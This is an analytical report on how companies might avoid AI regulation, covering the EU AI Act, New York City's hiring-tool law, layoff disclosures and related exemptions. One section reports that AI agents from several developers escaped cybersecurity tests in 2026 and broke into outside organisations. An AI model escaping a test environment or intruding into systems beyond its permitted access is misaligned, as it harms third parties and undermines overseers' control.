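Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on this definition on 6 February 2025. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed in July. Neither version binds the courts, and the Commission plans to update the guidelines as new cases arise.

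Most parts of the definition exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers even quantum and biological computers. A system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning after its release. The autonomy condition excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. Inference is therefore the main thing that separates AI from other software.

The guidelines define inference broadly to include how developers built the system as well as how it produces an answer. Both machine learning and programs that reason from knowledge specialists have encoded, such as early systems for medical diagnosis, count. But an introductory recital to the Act excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", and the guidelines list four groups of software that fall outside the definition.

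| Excluded group | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Tools that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods | Machine learning that makes a weather simulation run faster; software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | A database filter that finds last month's customers; a dashboard of sales by region |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules |
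| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average |

The boundaries of these groups are not sharp. The guidelines list sorting, searching and matching among the operations of knowledge-based AI, but also give sorting and filtering a database as an example of basic data processing. The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance, because a system built with machine learning is outside the definition if a basic statistical rule, such as an average, could do as well. A vendor that relied on this exclusion would have to argue that its product is no better than such a rule, which its own advertising would probably contradict.

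The first group includes methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower's default, from a weighted sum of facts about the case. A lender that has used it for decades might cite this exclusion, especially because the guidelines treat long-established use as a sign of basic data processing. But the passage concerns software that improves or speeds up mathematical optimisation, and it probably does not extend to scoring people.

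### Putting a person between the model and the decision

Suppose a bank uses the "human veneer" that Yew and colleagues predict, so that its model recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks to confirm. The bank could argue that the system is neither fully machine-based nor autonomous, because it relies partly on a human and can't act by itself. Yew and colleagues cite a similar argument about American medical devices, where software can sometimes fall outside the rules if a professional reviews its output. They worry that people rely too much on such advice, so adding a reviewer does little to reduce the risk.

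The worry is reasonable, but the legal argument is weak. "Varying levels" of autonomy include low ones. The European Commission considers a system independent enough if it produces a recommendation on its own from information a person typed in. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate. If the employer applied the suggestion automatically, it would become a decision. The Act lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs, so adding a reviewer only changes which listed output the product produces.

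The claim that the system is not machine-based is no stronger, because the model runs on a computer no matter who reads its output. The definition also concerns how a system is designed to operate, and a customer's adding a review step does not change that design.

Yew and colleagues have better support in the recital, which says that AI systems have some capability to operate without human intervention. A court could take this to mean that a system must be able to act unaided. But that reading would exclude software that only recommends, and the definition would then have little reason to list recommendations among the outputs. Yew and colleagues asked lawmakers to clarify that systems with human veneers are covered. The Commission's guidelines largely do this for software that advises people, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

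### Putting ordinary software around the model

The second tactic that Yew and colleagues predict is adding a layer of conventional software. They call it "reverse AI washing" because it presents AI as ordinary software, while companies more often present ordinary software as AI. In one version, an AI model prepares data for a program that follows fixed rules. In another, the model generates data in advance, and a keyword search retrieves it.

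Suppose a model scores every job applicant overnight and saves the scores in a database. In the morning, a recruiter opens a program that lists the applicants from highest to lowest score. Taken by itself, this program looks like the database filter in the guidelines. But it relies on scores from a model that plainly makes inferences. To avoid the law, the company would have to persuade a regulator to treat two parts of one product as separate systems and to ignore the model.

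The case is harder if the company deletes the model before anyone uses the product. A model could learn from past hiring decisions how much each qualification should count, and the developer could copy the results into a fixed table that gives five points for a degree and three for each year of experience. No AI runs when the recruiter adds up the points. But the recital's exclusion requires that people alone define the rules, and here a model helped define them. The European Commission also limits the category of basic data processing to systems that involve no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle".

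The company could try the exclusion for simple prediction instead, since a short table of points may perform no better than a basic statistical rule. This argument is more likely to succeed than the others, but the company has to actually change the product and give up whatever accuracy the complex model added. Applicants may not benefit, because a simple table can reproduce any bias in past decisions just as a complex model would.

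### Declaring a harmless purpose

A firm gains fairly little by denying that its product is AI, because the European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU AI Act. Most duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, so a provider may do better to accept that its product is AI but deny that it is high-risk.

The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intends for the system. Under Article 3(12), the evidence of this intended purpose includes the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A manual that forbids using the product for hiring is therefore little protection if the sales team advertises it to recruiters. But the provider writes all of these documents, so a careful provider can make them consistent.

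Yew and colleagues' main example is education. A provider could present a product for schools as a general-purpose model with uses in education, and they note that companies already offer schools products described as general. This strategy works less well for a finished tutoring app than they suggest. Meyers and colleagues explain that the Act treats general-purpose models and the systems built on them as separate layers with separate providers. An app that grades pupils is still an AI system for education, even if a general-purpose model runs inside it.

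A general label helps the provider more when the customer chooses the risky use, for instance when a school uses an ordinary chatbot to mark exams. The school has changed the system's intended purpose and can take on the provider's duties, even though it did not build the system and can hardly test it.

Article 6(3) offers another way out. A system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It has to meet one of four conditions:

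- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

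Software that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify for the exemption. Software that ranks applicants would not, because it profiles them, even if a recruiter reviews the ranking. A product that writes a "summary for recruiters" is harder to classify. It is probably preparatory if it lists each applicant's previous jobs, but if it picks out strengths and weaknesses, it is evaluating people, whatever the provider calls it.

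The provider makes this assessment itself, which Yew and colleagues call a "self-grading loophole". They suggest that the EU consider independent risk assessments. The provider must still document its reasoning before it sells the product and give the documentation to the authorities if they ask. An investigator can then compare the stated reasons with the product, but first has to find out that the product exists.

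There has been little chance to see how providers use the exemption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly to delay some of the Act's rules, according to Meyers and colleagues. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027.

The delay may also give providers a reason to release products early. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission gave the original cut-off as 2 August 2026. If the cut-off moves with the start date, a provider can release a system before December 2027 and then argue that each later update is minor.

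### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best evidence on how firms use a legal definition comes from New York City, which has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use such a tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. If the tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio.

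The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this phrase in a rule in 2023. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things with the tool's score, ranking or recommendation:

- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

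The New York Civil Liberties Union warned that the city's proposed rule would undercut the law (NYCLU, 2023).

Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 25%. The law covers the tool. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers it, although the software is the same and still affects who gets the job. Giving the score and the interview equal weight has the same effect, because the score then doesn't outweigh the interview.

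This does not work if the software alone decides who gets an interview, because the employer then rejects people at that stage based only on the output. In a similar example from the City of New York, an employer needs an audit for a tool that screens CVs early in the process, even though people make the final choice.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains that a company can properly say it is outside New York City's law if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. The human veneer, a weak argument under the EU's definition, is therefore a lawful way to avoid the city's rules if the manager's role is real. Deliveroo's substitution clause worked similarly because the riders' right to send a substitute was genuine, even though few had any use for it.

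Whether the law applies also depends on what the software produces. The rule covers scores, tags, rankings and recommendations, but it excludes software that only transcribes or translates. An employer could replace a score of 82 out of 100 with a paragraph about the applicant and argue that the law no longer applies. The city could reply that a paragraph ending in "strong candidate" is a recommendation.

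The city's rule does cover methods in which a computer "at least in part" chooses the inputs or their relative importance, so an employer cannot escape it by adding a few handwritten rules to a model.

### Hardly any employers published an audit

To test compliance, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of those that had recently hired Cornell University graduates and others, such as large providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for bias audits and notices to candidates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

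| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both documents. The other 380 may not have broken the law, because employers it doesn't cover don't have to publish anything. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the rest are violating the law.

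The method also had limits. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Cornell graduates mostly take professional jobs, and employers may use these tools differently when they hire warehouse or shop workers. The law had been in force for only about four months, and some employers might still have been looking for an auditor.

However, a shortage of auditors cannot explain the low numbers for long. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of by early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one.

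### Non-use, lawful exclusion or breach

Some employers are silent because they don't use the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to avoid them, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This is a real change in practice, but it may not be the one the city wanted, because the people who take over the screening can also be biased and the law doesn't require an audit of their decisions.

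Other employers use the tools but have decided that the law does not cover them. Of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This figure doesn't separate employers without a tool from those that gave their tool less weight, and employers with something to hide were probably less likely to answer. But some clearly judged for themselves whether they were covered. One published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Others announced that they did not rely "solely" on such tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion.

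The rest are in breach, and there is some evidence that such employers exist. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers may have kept bad results private, or those with good tools may have been more willing to commission an audit.

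Keeping a bad audit result private can make financial sense for an employer. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but only if the city notices the breach. A published audit could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

New York City mostly did not enforce its AI hiring law for the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials had reviewed bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

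The comptroller found that the city missed problems even at companies it had reviewed. According to DLA Piper, these companies had published audits, so the findings do not indicate how many employers without published audits broke the law. The department has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That would let it compare the weights in an employer's hiring policy with what the employer's recruiters do.

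### No employer blames automation for its layoffs

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers announcing a large layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it, according to National Law Review. Employers answer by ticking a box on the announcement form, and those that say yes must name the technology.

GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that in almost a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and none of them cited AI. Writing in December, Giella (2026) reported the same result for the first year in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

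Unlike the city's hiring law, the form goes to every employer that announces a large layoff, so the number of employers asked is known. If automation had contributed to layoffs at just 2% of them, and all had answered honestly, the chance of no yes among 162 employers would be

0.98^162 ≈ 0.038

or about 4%. Either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs, or some employers did not report it.

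A New York Fed survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey supports the first explanation. More of them were using AI than a year earlier, but very few reported laying people off because of it. Some had reduced hiring instead, which the layoff form does not record. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, cites the New York forms as evidence of "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

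National figures seem to show the opposite. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by Giella. But these figures also depend on what employers choose to say. A company may want to tell investors, but not the state, that it is replacing workers with AI, so the national figures could be too high and the state's too low.

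The form itself may be part of the problem. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, says employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. If a company installs a chatbot in January and lays off half its support staff in June after losing a customer, it can't tell from the form whether the chatbot "contributed".

Many smaller cuts are never reported on the form either. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, says the duty applies to employers with at least 50 full-time staff. They must file if they lay off at least 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of a site's workforce. A company that replaces 20 workers with software, or doesn't fill jobs when people leave, doesn't have to file.

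California's new law will probably not capture much more. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law takes effect in July 2027 and requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology "caused" a mass layoff. "Caused" is harder to establish than "contributed", so an employer with several reasons for a layoff can more easily leave AI out. The law also keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties.

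New York's legislature has tried a broader approach. In June 2026 it passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report yearly on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could reveal unfilled jobs as well as layoffs. In August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate.

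### "Material", "substantial" and "controlling"

Whether a law applies can depend on how it describes the software's influence on a decision. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 covers an output that "materially influences" a decision. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed laws that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor, according to Yew and colleagues. They suggest this would let Workday argue that the law doesn't cover a product that merely collects signals from several AI tools.

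The table applies these wordings to a hypothetical hiring tool. The tool's score counts for 30% of the decision, the interview for 40% and references for 30%. The score sometimes changes who gets the job.

| Rule | What the software has to do | Does the rule cover the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Infer how to produce an output such as a recommendation | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Serve a listed use such as hiring, and either profile people or fail to qualify for the exemption | Yes, because it profiles applicants |
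| Colorado SB 26-189 | Be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome | Yes |
| Local Law 144, the statute alone | "Substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Arguably |
| Local Law 144, with the city's rule | Be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule another conclusion | No |
| Workday's proposals | Be a "controlling" factor | Probably not |

The difference is even larger for an employer that uses three AI tools, gives each score a third of the weight and gives no weight to human judgment. No single score controls the decision or outweighs the other two, so the employer could claim to be outside both Workday's wording and the second test in New York City's rule. The city would have to argue that the three scores are one output on which the employer relies entirely. In Colorado, the employer could not make the same claim, because each score is plainly more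 than a minimal factor.

Colorado's test is also easier to check against what recruiters did. An investigator can ask whether applicants would have fared differently without the score. If recruiters' choices matched the software's ranking in 980 of 1,000 cases, that suggests influence, but they might have made the same choices anyway. Stronger evidence would come from hiding the ranking from some recruiters and comparing their choices with those of recruiters who saw it. By contrast, the weights in New York City's rule can come from the employer's own policy document, which recruiters may not follow.

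A definition is harder to evade if a firm has to change its product or its decision to fall outside it. To escape Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, a developer has to remove the learning or reasoning from its software, while an employer can escape New York City's Local Law 144 by changing the percentage weight it gives a tool's score. It also helps to require firms that consider themselves exempt to record their reasons, as Article 6(4) of the EU Act does for providers. An employer that decides the New York City law doesn't apply to it files nothing, so the city can't distinguish it from an employer that has no tool or one that is hiding a bad audit.

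Broad definitions cover many harmless products. The EU addresses this by imposing few duties on most AI systems, but the dispute then becomes whether a system is high-risk, and the provider describes the system's purpose and makes the first assessment. Colorado's exclusion for chatbots has a similar weakness, because it depends partly on a policy that the company writes. General discrimination law avoids the problem, since a rejected applicant can sue whether or not the employer's software counts as AI. According to Giella, courts have also let claims against software vendors proceed, including one against Workday.

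## Can a company arrange its work outside the law's reach?

A company can also change where its AI runs, who runs it or what it is used for, without changing the product or its description. The EU AI Act leaves such openings for research, models that stay inside a company, open-source releases, firms that are not the provider, and firms outside Europe. Companies have long used similar openings in other areas of law. The first real test of the openings in the AI Act concerns research.

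### Research, and the agents that got out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, including their output, that a developer creates and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a developer places the AI on the market or puts it into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) would cover a model Google DeepMind helped build to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies, if scientists only ever use it to study flies. A chatbot still in training falls under Article 2(8) and loses that exemption on release.

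Yew and colleagues predict that firms will organise commercial work as research, because the research exemption in Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude research by companies. A firm could claim the exemption without publishing anything, patent the results to keep competitors out, and start selling only once it can easily afford to comply. It could also use exempt work in its products. Datasets released only for research have already been used commercially, sometimes through a deliberate practice known as data laundering. But the Act applies to a product once the firm sells it in the EU, so this lets the firm avoid scrutiny only of the research stage.

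The research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act is hard to stretch because research must be a system's "sole" purpose. Under Recital 25, any other system that people may use for research remains subject to the Act, so a general-purpose model that also writes advertisements does not qualify. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, interprets the exemption narrowly by comparing it with the EU's chemicals law, which treats laboratory science more lightly than research aimed at a product. Under that law, laboratory science means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory.

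By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would count as science, but work on using chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo accepts that the comparison has limits. The particle collider at CERN is enormous but plainly scientific, and a discovery about how models learn can be used to design the next product.

The exemptions became a practical issue in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got into three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google reported a similar incident with its Gemini model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies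 formal requests for information. Lawyers responded that the research exemption covers such testing, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October.

OpenAI and Anthropic make general-purpose models commercially, so the lawyers' argument has to rest on Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release but not real-world testing. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data. Although the agents attacked real organisations, their accidental escape from a simulated environment doesn't fit that definition well.

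The Commission gave Soares a better answer, which is that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This is convincing for a model that the company eventually sells, because the duties can then reach back over its development, but less so for a model that nobody outside the company ever uses. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

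If the duties depend on eventual release, a developer whose model misbehaves in testing could cancel the release and argue that the Act never applied. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares quotes, sees a similar weakness in enforcement, because providers can say they have shut down the model in question and now use a different one.

The Commission appears to believe that the duties apply during testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, which happened in May and involved the software library RubyGems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was also reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

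On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

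There is no sign that either company labelled its tests as research to escape the Act. Developers have good reasons to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Article 2(8) exists partly to let them. The dispute is therefore about a possible gap in the law and is not yet an example of avoision.

### Models that never leave the company

A provider's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business. A developer that uses a model only internally might never do so. The rule for AI systems, the products that developers build around models, is broader because it also applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU.

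Recital 97 of the Act lifts the duties for a developer that uses its own model purely for internal processes, but only if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, concludes that a company whose internal model is essential to a product, or affects individuals, is a provider even if it never releases the model. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines also list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market. A developer whose model only sorts office mail would probably be exempt, but a model that writes most of the code for a chatbot the company sells in Europe is much harder to call inessential.

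Pistillo reaches the same result another way. A model needs access to files, tools and computers to do useful work inside a company, so the developer has to build a system around it. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The internal system therefore brings the model under the Act. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

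This reasoning has a geographical weakness, because putting a system into service for a company's own use counts only if the use is in the EU. A developer could therefore restrict the system to its staff in California. Pistillo answers that the Act also applies when people in the EU use a foreign system's output, for instance when employees in Paris work with its research results. But a developer with no European staff on the project could avoid that too, and Pistillo calls the whole question open.

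California's SB 53 resolves most of this question by explicitly covering internal use. A large frontier developer has to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models internally, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The table compares how the two laws apply to a large developer with an unreleased frontier model.

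| How the developer uses the model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in California use it for minor office tasks | Probably outside | Covered |
| Staff in California use it to build a chatbot for sale in the EU | Arguably covered, if the model is essential to the product | Covered |
| Staff in Paris use it as a programming assistant | Arguably covered, as a system for the company's own use in the EU | Covered |

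American state laws also have gaps. Their main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), although Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act also lists development as a trigger. A developer that never deploys a model may therefore have to give the state a risk assessment but not publish a report on that model.

Developers already use models internally for long periods. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The EU had not adopted the AI Act when GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the delay was not a way to avoid it. A developer could also keep a model in-house permanently.

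Whatever the motive, keeping the most capable models internal would put them where the Act is least certain to apply. It would also weaken enforcement. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but such a request would have little effect on a model that was never on that market.

### What an open-source licence waives

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, banned practices, or systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

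For general-purpose models, the Act waives much less. An open-source provider does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on its model. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. To qualify, it must release the model under a licence that lets others use, change and share it, and publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information.

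The waiver lets a provider publish information instead of filing it. It excludes models with systemic risk because their providers must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, and publishing the parameters achieves none of this. Publishing can even increase the risks, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A provider therefore cannot get the waiver by choosing an open licence if the Act classes its model as posing systemic risk.

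Below that level, Yew and colleagues expect open-washing. A firm could leave out documentation, require users to sign up, or release a model that is too expensive for most others to run. It could also omit the safety filters and watermarking tools that a European company would need to use the model lawfully. Yew and colleagues object that the Act does not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have since reduced this problem by rejecting licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that exclude companies with many users.

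Meta's licence for its Llama models has a restriction of this last kind. A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for permission to use it. Meta introduced the clause in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and it seems aimed at large competitors. The licence is evidence that firms market restricted models as open, but not that they do so to escape regulation. The waiver is also a weak motive, because few firms would give away a valuable model to avoid preparing two sets of documents.

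### Passing the provider's duties to a customer

Since providers have most of the duties under the Act, a company benefits when someone else counts as the provider. Article 25 makes a customer the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider normally then has to supply documentation and technical help. However, it does not have to hand over the documentation if it clearly specified, for instance in one sentence of its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway can then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

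EU data protection law has a similar division of roles and a longer record of disputes over them. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and has most of the duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, said it was a processor after its transfers of payment data to the US Treasury became public in 2006. European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT was a controller because it had itself made important decisions about the data. The General Data Protection Regulation, which came later, likewise treats a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing as the controller for that processing.

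The SWIFT case shows that firms do use role labels defensively and that regulators can look past them. Microsoft made a similar argument, cited by Yew and colleagues, that schools were responsible for students' data. But the AI Act's definition of a provider is more formal than the definition of a controller, because it depends partly on whose name is on the product. A developer could sell a recruitment system through an independent reseller that puts its own brand on it. The reseller would then be the provider, even if it understood little about how the system worked.

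Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the developer of a general-purpose model and the customer that adapts it jointly determine what it produces. A customer can adapt a model lightly, by writing prompts or connecting it to the customer's documents, or more deeply, by fine-tuning it. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can find out who caused a problem. If the original behaves properly under standard tests, the customer's changes or use probably caused the problem.

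One of their examples is a maintenance assistant that gives a factory worker dangerous instructions because it consulted an outdated manual. If the customer supplied the manual and the original model doesn't make the mistake without it, the customer is responsible. The method is less helpful when both sides contribute to the problem, for instance when a customer's data amplify a slight bias already in the model. It also requires the developer to keep old versions of the model available.

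Hacker and Holweg would require the developer to test the model under general conditions and the customer to test it for its actual use. They would decide when a customer becomes a provider by combining a compute test, like the Commission's one-third rule, with an assessment of whether the customer's change adds risk. Anyone who became a provider this way would also become the manufacturer under EU product liability law, which would give customers a strong reason to read the contract closely and refuse the role.

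### Running the AI abroad, or staying out of Europe

Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use their system's output. Recital 22 gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor to do work using a high-risk system. A bank in Lyon would be very close to this example if it had an office in Manila use AI to score its loan applicants.

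The bank could use the human veneer here too, by having an employee in Manila make the final decision. Yew and colleagues also imagine a technical version, in which several AI models abroad label a video and a conventional program combines the labels into one tag for a European search engine. Either arrangement gives the company a poor argument if the employee approves nearly every score or the program only merges the labels. Using an employee in Manila still has a practical advantage, because a French regulator can't easily inspect the office there to find out how much the employee really decides.

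When users sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, Google argued that the law did not apply because the conduct took place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs at issue and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. Moving servers abroad should help a European deployer even less, because the AI Act covers any deployer established or located in the EU, wherever its computers are.

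Training outside the EU is a more serious problem. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers copying done during training outside the EU. Recital 106 states that the duty applies wherever the training took place. A recital can guide how the Act is interpreted, but it cannot extend copyright law to other countries.

A company can also keep a product out of the EU. This is compliance rather than evasion, because the company gives up the European market and the law has nothing there to regulate. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It released them there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models that could process images from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Neither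 company gave the AI Act as its main reason.

Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. The clause will probably not protect a provider that keeps serving customers in Paris, because only its paperwork has changed. To make a real change, the provider also has to block European users.

The option to leave also gives companies influence over the law. Lancieri describes a contest on two levels, in which governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their national interests while companies try to influence or capture those rules. A threat to withhold a popular product puts pressure on a government that fears falling behind. If a group of countries adopts common rules, leaving becomes harder to justify, because a company that leaves would lose all of their markets at once. Lancieri thinks the obstacles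 to such agreements will push countries towards isolation. Companies would then find it harder to serve several markets with one product, and some would presumably withhold products more often.

### Which of these routes firms have taken

Of the five methods, choosing where to operate has the best-documented use, because Apple and Meta openly cited regulation when they held products back. That is evidence of firms withholding products, though, not of firms processing data abroad and sending back the results. Shifting roles ranks second, based on cases from data protection law. Internal use is third because, although developers certainly keep powerful models in-house, nobody has shown that they do it to escape the law. Research is fourth, since the argument about the escaped agents comes from lawyers and the clearest abuses of research exemptions involve whaling and patents, not automation.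 Open release ranks last because it exempts developers from few rules, and from none for the models that worry regulators most.

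## Can rules be written to follow substance instead of labels?

Lawmakers usually close gaps one at a time, as the United States did when it rewrote its chip rule, and firms then look for the next gap. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, compare this to the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever a player knocks one down. The alternative is a rule that lets an authority act on what an arrangement achieves, whatever its form. Tax, competition and export law all contain such rules. The tax versions seem to reduce avoidance, but they also leave honest firms less certain how the law will apply to them.

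### What a tax authority can disregard

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority deny a transaction's tax benefit even if the transaction complies with every specific provision. Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski (2025) describe Poland's rule in *General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR) and the CIT Gap in Poland*. It applies if the tax benefit contradicts the purpose of the law, if obtaining it was one of the firm's main purposes, and if the firm's method was artificial. Signs of artificiality include dividing a business without good reason and using intermediaries that have no economic function. When the rule applies, the authority taxes the firm as if it had done what a reasonable firm would have done.

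Suppose a manufacturer transfers its brand to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pays the subsidiary royalties, which reduce the manufacturer's taxable profit at home. The subsidiary has no staff and does nothing with the brand. Even if each contract is valid, the tax authority can ignore the subsidiary and tax the royalties as the manufacturer's own profit.

*The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether these rules change behaviour. It compares firms before and after their countries adopted or strengthened such a rule, using firms in other countries as a control. Tax avoidance fell significantly. It fell most among firms that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. However, governments often tighten several tax rules at once, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

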